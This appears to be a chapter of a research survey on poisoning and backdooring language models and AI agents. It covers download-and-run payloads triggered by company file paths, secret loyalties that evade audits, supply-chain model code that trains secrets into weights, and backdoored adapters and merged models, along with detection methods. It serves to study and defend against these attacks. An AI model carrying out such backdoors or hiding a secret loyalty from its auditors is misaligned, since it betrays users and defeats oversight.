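Pretraining data are the easiest for an outsider to poison, since most of the text comes from the public web, but the poison has to survive every later stage of training. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it.

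They compared two triggers. The rare string was a sequence of characters that does not occur in normal text, and the attacker would have to place it where the agent will read it. The ordinary string was a file path containing a particular company's name. These are the results after all the clean training, as percentages:

| Parameters | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary string, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
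|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

In the headline figures, 92.7% and 10.5%, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. Hu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker who will accept any victim, but the single-attempt rate, which is much lower, is the right measure of the risk in one particular task.

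Success with the rare string is also concentrated in a small group of prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts produced the payload at least once, whereas 32 independent attempts per prompt, each with a 1.8% chance of success, would have produced it at least once for about 44% (1 − 0.982^32).

Clean training had little effect on the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the ordinary string's 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. On prompts without a trigger, the models almost never produced the payload, and their ordinary abilities matched those of an unpoisoned model. Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as fact led to the 92.7% rate, while imitation conversations that acted it out led to a rate of 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training changes how a model responds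 in conversation but does not correct what it believes. If they are right, developers cannot protect themselves by filtering out text that looks like a chat with an AI system.

The rates rose with model size in every configuration, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. This is weak evidence for that prediction, because they tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The results also varied widely with the random seed. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary string's 32-attempt rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

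This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the one that produced gibberish. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 250, which had been enough for gibberish, no model of any size produced the payload. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced it at least once for 1.4% of prompts. An exact command is harder to learn than nonsense, and Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish right after pretraining, before any later training that might have weakened the backdoor. Either difference could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated them.

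### A trigger that the victim's own files supply

If the trigger is a rare string, the attacker has to return after deployment and put it where the agent will read it. The file-path trigger avoids this step. A company's computers are likely to have directories with its name in them, so employees will supply the trigger whenever they ask an agent to work there. The attacker does not need to know when this happens or have any route into the company's network.

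It also limits the attack to the one organisation whose name appears in the path. The defender cannot simply strip the trigger from the input, because the agent needs the path to do its job.

The attack works only if the model also responds to the name in paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, since an outsider cannot know how a company arranges its files. Hu and colleagues tested this on 982 such paths. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% on these paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

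The two tests used different tasks, so they don't show that ordinary strings are about nine times as effective as rare ones. The prompts with a company path were requests to set something up, which can naturally involve downloading and running a script. For the rare string, the researchers deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The setup requests may therefore have made the payload more likely by themselves. The poison was certainly necessary, because an unpoisoned model never produced the payload on the same prompts. But the tests without a trigger did not include setup requests with the company's name removed, so it is hard to say how much of the 92.7% depends on the name. The activation condition is weaker but remains, because somebody at the targeted company still has to use the poisoned model, with permission to run commands, on a task that involves such a path.

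### Can attackers reach the data?

All of these experiments begin with the poison already in the dataset or in the environment that produces it. In February 2025, He and colleagues argued that most research on poisoning is wrong to start there. The first of their two premises is that attackers can rarely get at the data. Developers filter web text for safety and quality before pretraining, supervise the people who write and annotate data for later stages, and often keep their datasets private. Businesses that fine-tune a model usually collect their own examples, in amounts small enough to check.

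Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this premise for web text. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites with automated tools, and estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data as a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

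They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the tools behind an open training dataset. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters. Poisoned comments therefore survived on about 0.13% of all the pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

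At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final dataset has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts fail because the page takes no comments, so the attacker would post closer to 6,000 comments, which is within reach of an ordinary spam operation. The filters remove most of the poison, as He and colleagues said they would, but only because they remove most pages. Pages with natural comments passed at 7.2%, not much more often than the poisoned ones. A quality filter of this kind makes the attacker try more pages without detecting the poison.

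By the same arithmetic, the attack on command-line agents is much harder, because getting 500,000 documents into the data would mean trying about 370 million pages. This estimate depends on one set of filters. It may also understate the number of pages needed, because Graf and colleagues could not see whether a site has defences against automated posting. The access premise is therefore wrong for attacks that need a few hundred documents but still looks sound for those that need hundreds of thousands.

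The reply to He and colleagues is less complete for fine-tuning data. Environment poisoning shows that a business that collects its own examples can still take in an outsider's poison, and a small dataset is no protection when 100 examples are enough. But Boisvert and colleagues chose the share of poisoned examples in the tau-Bench test and put the injection on pages that their own agents were visiting. Nobody has yet made an estimate like Graf's of how often a real teacher would come across an attacker's page. He and colleagues allow that attackers might get in through web crawls or by posing as annotators, but their main complaint, that researchers assume access when they should measure it, still holds for fine-tuning data.

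### Does clean data dilute the poison?

The second premise of He and colleagues is that poison will lose its effect even if it gets into the training data, because a language model goes through so many stages of training. Clean data could weaken the poison by outnumbering it in the same training run or by overwriting its effect in a later one.

The sample-count results are already evidence against the first. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make the poison work. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these examples alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German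 instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so the training run cannot tell which of them goes with the hidden trait. It attributes the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and nothing shows when the user asks about something else. The clean examples have the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. The share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation when the name is present is

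L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 closely similar clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%.

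This affects screening as well as dilution. A developer who tested a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a model on it would see no bad behavior until the batch was mixed with the rest of the data. Reading the examples would not reveal the problem either.

The effect required about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. They tested language models with at most 8 billion parameters and used LoRA in nearly all the experiments. In a more worrying setting, where the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers only from 6.7% to 15.7%. So clean data does not generally strengthen poison, but a developer cannot count on it to weaken poison.

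He and colleagues have better support on later stages of training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. For the backdoor that switched GPT-3.5 Turbo to German, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate to below 30%. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data so that models would favour one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the highest dose of poison raised the preference by 19 percentage points, and clean fine-tuning reduced the rise to 2.6 points.

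In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept more of the backdoor, whereas in Graf's they kept less of the bias. The kind of behaviour planted probably explains much of this difference. A preference between two companies can affect answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary training may change it. But if a command appears only next to a certain file path, clean examples that never mention such a path can't change it. Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors in checkpoints persisted, but this is weaker evidence here because they had planted them at poisoning rates that someone who only contributes data could rarely achieve.

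He et al. had asked for experiments in which the attacker poisons one early stage and the backdoor has to survive all the later ones. Hu's study is such an experiment, and it shows that a backdoor can survive. But it used half a million documents, and the evidence that outsiders can reach pretraining data is convincing only for a few hundred. Until somebody shows a harmful backdoor that needs few documents and also survives all the later stages, the two premises together remain a fair argument against the most ambitious pretraining attacks.

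Poisoned data is much harder to dismiss as a threat in the last round of fine-tuning before a model goes into use, when 100 examples can be enough and there may be no later training to overwrite their effect. A data-only attacker needs the least against a company that fine-tunes an agent on recordings it bought or took from the open web and then deploys it directly.

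## Control of the training run: insiders, contractors and compromised code

An attacker who controls the training run can choose the data, change what is rewarded during training, test the result and alter the final weights. This attacker can be an employee of the developer, a contractor hired to fine-tune a company's model, or an outsider who tampers with the victim's training software. An attacker who only contributes data depends on the victim using enough of it and training in a way that keeps the backdoor.

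| Attacker | What they can change | Traces they leave | Conditions they can meet at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider at the developer | Data, objective, reward and final weights, depending on the job | Stored datasets, code changes, access logs, earlier checkpoints | Planting, adoption and survival |
| Contractor | Everything about the tuning job | The delivered weights and whatever records the contract requires | Planting and adoption, plus survival if the customer trains no further |
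| Outsider with compromised software | Whatever the code handles, such as the loss or the saved weights | The malicious code, which other users of the software can inspect | Planting and adoption, plus survival if the victim trains no further |

The invented figures used earlier for Attacker A, who published a model from a new account, show how much this control helps an attacker. A had about a one-in-a-million chance of harming any given organisation (0.001 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.1). If A instead worked on the model that the organisation was certain to use, and planted the backdoor after the last round of training, adoption and survival would both be certain, and the chance of harm would rise 2,000-fold to about 0.2%. If A could also type the trigger into the finished product, the chance would be 9.9%.

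### Insiders at the developer

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in 2024 that it had fired someone who "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). According to an internal notice reported by the South China Morning Post, an intern who was unhappy with how the team allocated resources had tampered with code to disrupt a research project. ByteDance then sued the intern (Insurance Journal, *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case*, 2024). The intern denied the accusation and blamed a colleague, according to a person who spoke to Yicai Global. The alleged damage was wasted computing time, and nobody claimed to have found a backdoor. But if ByteDance's account is right, even an intern had enough access to tamper with the code of a training run.

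In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that insiders have a particular advantage in the stages after pretraining, because they can read the filters that screen the data and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet these data less strictly than web text, because developers expect attacks from the web and underestimate the threat from their own staff. But they overstate the need for inside access when they treat it as almost a requirement for poisoning these stages. Environment poisoning lets an outsider tamper with data that a developer's own agents collect, although only an insider can look at the result and try again.

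Banerjee and Aarne are also too optimistic about how visible direct changes to the weights would be. They expect such changes to stand out because developers routinely save checkpoints and record the loss at each one. But their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, both damage the model. A targeted edit need not, as Dabholkar and colleagues' experiments with moderation models showed. Comparing the released file with the last logged checkpoint would reveal even a tiny edit, but Banerjee suspects in an earlier essay that developers in a hurry skip such checks.

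An insider with access to deployment can also replace the whole model with one trained elsewhere, bypassing every safeguard on the training data. The company could detect the swap by checking the running model against a signed record of the approved weights.

### Rewards and human feedback

An insider who controls the reward can plant a backdoor without writing any examples of it. In the earlier case, all eight attempts at a triggered task score 1, so training neither encourages nor discourages a payload that doesn't affect the score. If two of the attempts contain the payload and the insider has altered the checking program to add 0.4 points for it, the average becomes 1.1. Those two attempts then get an advantage of +0.3 and the others get −0.1, so training makes the payload more common, provided the model already produces it occasionally.

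Many developers also train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, and let it score the main model during reinforcement learning. A common formula for the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is the reward that the reward model gives. Suppose an attacker supplies a share f of the comparisons that contain the trigger and always prefers the payload, while everyone else prefers the honest reply. The gap in reward that best fits those comparisons is ln(f/(1 − f)), which favours the payload only if f is above one half. An attacker who supplies 10% of the comparisons on a common topic gets a gap of −2.2, so the honest reply still wins. With a rare phrase, the attacker may supply nearly all of them. But reinforcement learning then has to include prompts with that phrase, or the flaw in the reward model never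 reaches the main model. An insider can add such prompts, while a member of the public who submits ratings cannot count on it.

Analyses published since 2024 mention this route more often than they test it. Banerjee and Aarne describe users who provoke the replies they want and then rate them highly, which could gradually shift a model that learns from its users. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an online essay on how attackers might create such models, lists corrupting human or AI feedback as a possibility. Neither measures how many ratings an attack would need, so there is much less evidence for this route than for poisoned examples.

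### Models that are secretly loyal to an insider

The most ambitious threat from insiders is a secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) applies this term to a model that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. The actor, called the principal, could be an executive, a company or a state. A model with a broad secret loyalty would judge for itself when and how to help its principal, rather than wait for a fixed trigger.

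Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, gives three conditions that must hold before a secretly loyal model could do catastrophic harm. The principal must be able to train in the intended loyalty, and the model must be able to hide it and have enough ability and access to act on it. Banerjee worries most about senior staff, because they can reach the training systems and bypass security requirements.

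The best evidence that the training can work comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit harmful acts that would benefit one politician. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't and at most 1% when the beneficiary was a different politician. The behaviour was less dependable in conversations with an automated auditor. Even an auditor given the whole secret elicited it in only 40% to 50% of attempts. The smallest model produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of attempts before any such training.

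Planting this loyalty also took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a fixed trigger in the same set-up worked every time after 896. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* raises this as a difficulty for attackers who rely on poisoned data, since a lasting disposition may need far more examples than a single response. It is much less of a difficulty for an insider who assembles the dataset. A more serious objection is that Lamerton and Roger's models have one condition and one kind of response, which makes them closer to a backdoor triggered by a topic than to a model that plans on somebody's behalf.

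The evidence on concealment is mixed. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing the principal never found the loyalty, even when they knew the condition that activated it. Once they knew the principal, direct questions exposed it in three to five of 30 replies from each of the three models. Lamerton and Roger call this detection rate low, but an auditor needs only one genuine admission, provided they can recognise it. The researchers knew the secret and discarded false alarms by hand, which a real auditor could not do so easily. When the researchers mixed the loyal examples into a larger amount of ordinary data, no questioning method exposed the loyalty in more than one of 30 replies.

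Inspecting the training data revealed more. Another model rated 100 random conversations from each dataset for how worrying they looked. When 12.5% of the data were poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, and at 3.125% one of three was. These numbers are very small, and the check depends on the person running it being honest. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that screens a model for harmful content, so an insider might corrupt the monitor as well.

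The argument for the third requirement, ability and access, depends mostly on a forecast. Banerjee expects the danger to become catastrophic once models can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts the threshold at about the same point. Models already do a growing share of the work of developing their successors, but a loyalty that persists across generations requires much more than the narrow behaviour researchers have planted. The nearest thing to a real case is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. The incident shows that a deployed model can give one person's views special weight without telling its users, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted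 the behaviour.

Later training is another obstacle. If an insider plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months may remove it. Banerjee concludes that the attacker would have to either plant it at the very end or also train the model to resist correction, which is much harder. Developers keep training models after release, so the attacker may not be able to count on any stage being the last.

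Banerjee also gives reasons why defenders might handle secret loyalties more easily than harmful goals that arise by accident. Somebody has to give the instructions, so a company can monitor its staff's conversations with the AI systems that do its research. Models from other companies are unlikely to share the loyalty, so the company can use them to check the suspect model's work. There are also few plausible principals, about 25 leading candidates or perhaps 2,000 counting every insider with access.

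Monitoring staff is the weakest of these defences, because the executives Banerjee fears most are best able to switch it off. The short list of principals helps, but an auditor has to test each one under every possible condition. With 25 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that takes 50,000 conversations. An insider could plausibly plant a narrow loyalty today, but no one has yet demonstrated a broad one that survives further training.

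### Contractors

A contractor who fine-tunes a model for a customer makes every decision about the job and then hands over the weights. A commercial tuning provider has similar power but also keeps the weights. Because the customer has paid for the model, they will almost certainly adopt it unless it fails their tests. The contractor may also know the customer's products, file names and software, which makes it easier to choose a trigger that will appear when the model is used.

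A customer can learn little from the delivered weights about how the contractor trained the model. Comparing them with the base model shows that they have changed, but any fine-tuning would change them. The customer can also demand the data and code, but a dishonest contractor could hand over a clean set instead of what it used. It is safer to retrain the model from that material and deploy the result, though the customer must then pay for a second training run.

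A contractor who supplies only data has less control over the training run but may reach several developers at once. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in 2026. Fortune (2026) linked it to an attack on LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects applications to AI services. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Both outlets describe exposed data and possibly exposed training methods, but neither reports that anyone altered the data, which would have required write access.

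### Model code that defeats offline training

Some companies fine-tune on machines with no internet connection so that confidential data cannot leave. In April 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues at Nanjing University showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that this precaution fails if the company runs an attacker's model code. They assume the attacker publishes a model together with the code that defines its architecture. The victim controls the data, the training scripts and the computer, but has to run that code to load the model.

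During training, the code looks for text that resembles access keys, phone numbers and similar secrets. It assigns each secret a label that the attacker can work out later, and trains the model to respond to that label with the secret. The victim's log records only the loss on the ordinary task, so it does not directly show the extra training. When the victim offers the tuned model to the public, the attacker enters one label after another. Each answer includes a check code that lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones.

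Offline training does not prevent this theft because the secrets are in the weights, and the company itself moves the model to a public service. Deleting the malicious code after training would be too late. On a connected machine, the code could send the data directly to the attacker, so this method matters most to companies that train offline.

Li, Zhou and colleagues inserted artificial secrets into training data for three tasks at about 0.37% of the tokens, the share of private information they found in a real collection of company emails. On a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA, the attack recovered 98.4% of the secrets exactly in a programming task, 100% in medical questions and 99.1% in email summaries. Scores on the ordinary tasks fell by less than 3%. Zhang and colleagues' extraction attack, which uses only the weights, recovered none of these secrets, because a random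 key has no natural opening words for an attacker to guess.

The attack's success fell sharply once secrets made up more than about 0.67% of the tokens. It finds only the kinds of secret that the attacker anticipated, so removing credentials from the data before training would leave little to steal. Differential privacy at ε = 5 reduced recovery to zero, although the malicious code runs in the same program as that protection and could in principle switch it off.

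None of the four scanning tools flagged the code. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed it 20 times without mentioning poisoning or data theft, but it did describe parts of the code as non-standard engineering, which might make a careful reviewer look again. Training also took 13.8% longer, but a victim would notice this only by comparing it with a clean run.

The attacker needs a victim who runs code shipped with a model and later lets outsiders query the result. The first requirement is easy to meet because, according to Li, Zhou and colleagues, nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. A company can avoid the risk by choosing models whose architecture its own training software already supports. If it does run the code, and then lets outsiders query the tuned model without training it further, the attacker can get what they want from the model's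 answers.

### Compromised software packages

An attacker who takes over the build system of established software can reach its existing users without persuading anyone to try a new model. On June 1, 2026, attackers added malicious code to 32 software packages that Red Hat publishes, affecting more than 90 versions. They had taken over an employee's GitHub account and used it to bypass code review, according to Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave*. Microsoft (2026) found that the packages carried authentic signatures identifying their source, because the project's own automated system had published them.

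The malware was a worm called Miasma, which steals passwords and access keys from developers' machines and uses them to spread to other projects. By June 5 it had reached Microsoft's code on GitHub, where opening an infected project in some AI coding tools could run the worm. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, including one named llm-fine-tuning, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*.

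Miasma spread credential-stealing malware, not model backdoors. That repository's name does not mean that anyone tampered with a training run. An incident in April came closer to model training. According to OSV's advisory *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, found malicious code in versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. This code also appeared to collect credentials.

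These incidents make it realistic to assume that an outsider can run code where a victim trains models, but none is an example of an attacker using that access to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne plausibly suggest that this is because criminals earn more from theft and ransom than from tampering with a model. A state that wanted to influence one developer's model might weigh this differently, and stolen credentials could give it write access to the data or weights.

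Malicious code is also hard to hide for long in a popular package. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) records that the compromise became public on the day it happened. Fewer people read the code that accompanies a single model, so an attacker who wants to remain unnoticed through a victim's whole training run may do better to target that code.

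## Adapters, merged models and chat templates from third parties

A company can train a trusted base model on its own machines with clean software and still introduce a backdoor by using a third-party component. It might load an adapter trained for its field, merge its model with others that have useful skills, or download a compressed copy of a model that comes with a chat template. The attacker only has to publish a component that the company chooses to use, and needs no access to the company's data, code or training run.

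### Why a small adapter can change a model so much

Wherever an adapter attaches to a base model, it takes the internal values h that enter a weight matrix W and adds a correction to the result:

y = Wh + (α/r)BAh

The matrix A turns h into r numbers, B turns those numbers into a change in the output, and α sets the strength of the change. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take, but not how large it can be in any of them. Suppose r is 1, so that Ah is a single number. If training makes that number about 0.01 on ordinary prompts and 10 when the trigger is present, the change is 1,000 times as strong with the trigger. Adapters usually attach to several matrices in every layer, so they can adjust the model's calculation at many points. They don't have to contain the ability to write code or send data, because the base model already has it.

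Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running models, gives the example of a malicious adapter for an assistant used by drug researchers. The adapter is a 35-megabyte file made with one GPU and 270 training examples. It makes the assistant copy confidential data to an outside address before answering.

Measurements suggest that planting such a backdoor takes little poisoned data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter for prompt injections. The backdoor was meant to make the filter label an injection as harmless. With 10 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the attack success rate was 1.7%. With 25, it was 100%, and clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as without any poison. A 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples, with five giving a success rate of 58%.

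Lelle's attacker cannot insert text into the victim's prompts. That would seriously hinder many payloads, but an injection filter is meant to read text from strangers, so anyone who knows the trigger can send it to the filter.

With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 had an average attack success rate of 52.8%, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Clean accuracy was about the same at all three ranks. A customer who prefers low-rank adapters may therefore get some protection without losing clean accuracy, but an attacker who controls the training data can add more poisoned examples.

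An attacker can also start from an adapter that people already use. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes how to backdoor such an adapter without its original training data, by generating substitute examples for the same task. The attacker can then adjust the backdoor's strength without retraining. In tests on six adapted models, the method produced 50–70% less false triggering than earlier attacks, according to the paper's conference summary.

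### Finding a backdoored adapter

A customer who has the base model and the adapter can compare the model's behaviour with and without the adapter, or study the adapter's weights alone. Lelle tried both. The behavioural test put many phrases in front of injections and looked for phrases that got the injections past the filter. It identified every poisoned adapter when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, and 83–87% of them, with no false alarms, when none did. But one of its two measures failed completely on a second trigger made of common English words.

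An input has to resemble the trigger closely to activate the backdoor reliably. A backdoor trained on a citation of one technical standard also responded to 96% of other citations from the same series, but to only 17% of citations in the same format from other series. Testing a few typical citations therefore doesn't cover all of them.

Lelle's weight test measured how unevenly the adapter's changes were spread across the model. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on the smaller model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its AUC, the chance that a poisoned adapter scores higher than a clean one, was only 0.65; guessing would give 0.5. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The behavioural test worked on both models without adjustment, so it is more useful for a customer who uses several base models.

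*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports better results from examining weights alone. Accuracy was 97% on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, well above the 80% from labeling every adapter clean, and the false positive rate was below 2%. However, poisoned adapters are presumably much rarer on a public site than in that sample. If 10 of 10,000 adapters were poisoned, a 2% false positive rate would produce about 200 false alarms.

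In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model reviewer a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a model with 270 million parameters. The reviewer caught most backdoors in fully fine-tuned models but none in 48 backdoored adapters. It caught 41 of the 48 when it instead read a list of the words that each adapter made more likely on six example tasks. Making this list takes only twelve runs, six with the adapter and six without, and the reviewer doesn't need to know the trigger. A backdoor can evidently leave traces in a model's word probabilities even when its output looks normal. But Bulut chose example tasks of the same kind as those in which the payload appears, and a customer may not know which tasks to choose.

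*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. Lelle's and Bulut's results suggest that any such check needs testing on each base model, and that it should run the adapter as well as inspect its weights.

A customer who cannot decide whether an adapter is safe can also screen each prompt. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, found that a trigger tends to produce unusually large values in Ah at a few tokens. They measure this with

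s = M × log(1 + M/m)

where M is the largest value in the prompt and m is the average. If M is 10 and m is 1, s is about 24. If every token has the value 10, s is only about 7, so the score is highest when the large values are concentrated. LoRAScan monitors the 5% of attachment points that vary least on clean prompts and rejects a prompt whose score is far above normal. Across 75 adapters for five model families, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts, with few errors on clean ones. A trigger spread across the whole input, such as its length, might not produce such a spike.

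LoRAScan needs the adapter as a separate file. Many users add BA to W permanently, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes a backdoor harder to detect. Obidov and colleagues found that general defences, which work on the combined weights, performed worse than theirs. If the adapter is kept separate, a customer can also remove it and recover the clean base model.

Cleaning an adapter is less reliable than removing it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a mathematical edit that takes about five seconds and reduces the attack success rate to zero without knowledge of the trigger. One pass of reactivation training then restored the rate to 100%. Retraining on 100 to 1,000 clean examples instead kept the rate at zero through one pass of reactivation training, but a second pass raised it to 42–67%. The clean retraining also overwrote some of the skill the customer had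 chosen the adapter for.

### When a merged model inherits a backdoor

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model without further training, and it is popular because it takes little compute. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged descendants.

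The basic method, Task Arithmetic, subtracts the base model's weights from each parent's and adds the differences back together:

merged weights = base + λ(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights of parent i. With three parents and λ = 1/3, the merged model gets a third of each parent's change, including any part that encodes a backdoor. The other parents' changes may also interfere with the backdoor.

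Merging often disables an ordinary backdoor. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them backdoored. The attack success rate of a standard backdoor fell from 100% to zero with all four merging methods they tried. An attacker can compensate by scaling up the backdoor's change to the weights, but this may damage the model. One earlier attack still failed when its change was doubled. It succeeded every time when the change was multiplied by 3.5, but the merged model's accuracy at recognising hate speech fell from 85.8% to 60.8%.

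Yuan and colleagues avoided most of this damage by enlarging only the part of the change that carries the backdoor. After merging, the backdoor worked in 92–100% of triggered tests, and accuracy stayed close to that of a clean merge. The attacker has to know the base model, which is usually public, but not the other models being merged or the merging method.

Chen and colleagues adapted this attack to make a model answer harmful requests, and found that its survival depended on how the victim merged the model. They also built a new attack, SMOKE, whose backdoor does not work at all until someone merges the model. These are the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages:

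| Stage | Adapted Merge Hijacking | SMOKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Two models, Task Arithmetic | 93.3 | 92.5 |
| Three models, Task Arithmetic | 6.7 | 94.2 |
| Two models, DARE | 72.5 | 90.8 |
| Three models, DARE | 5.0 | 94.2 |
| Two models, TIES | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Three models, TIES | 91.7 | 93.3 |

Adding a third parent model nearly eliminated the older backdoor under Task Arithmetic and DARE, which drops some weight changes at random. It made almost no difference under TIES, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts between parents before combining them. These steps probably protect a backdoor that depends on a few large changes, so a developer can't assume that adding more parents will dilute a backdoor.

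SMOKE is similar to attacks in which fine-tuning a base model activates a backdoor, but the attacker simulates a merge at each training step instead of a fine-tuning run. The published model is only just safe, and merging shifts its weights enough to activate the backdoor. Across three model families, the attack success rate was zero before merging and 86–96% afterwards. Those rates count any reply that doesn't look like a refusal as a success. When another model judged whether the replies were harmful, the rates were 72–86%.

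The attack depends on the victim merging models that share the same base, and Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the merged model weakens the attack. They present the backdoored model as a safety specialist, which gives the victim a plausible reason to merge it. Adding it to a merge raised the safety score from 73.8% to 83.3%, although the coding score fell from 78.3% to 71.6%.

A developer should test the merged model as well as its parents. A detector that compares triggered with clean requests did no better than chance on the SMOKE models before merging but had an AUC of at least 0.94 afterwards. That test included triggered requests, which a developer can't write without knowing the trigger, so the detector would be most useful for screening requests once the model is running. Without the trigger, the merged Llama models also answered 8–18% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5%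 for clean merges. An ordinary safety test might reveal this difference. The merged Qwen models answered no harmful requests without the trigger.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack that splits a harmful change between separate models so that the merged model loses its safety training. Each model is harder to identify as harmful, but the victim is less likely to adopt them because the attack requires choosing all of the attacker's models. If a developer had a 5% chance of choosing each of two models independently, the chance of choosing both would be 0.25%.

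### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

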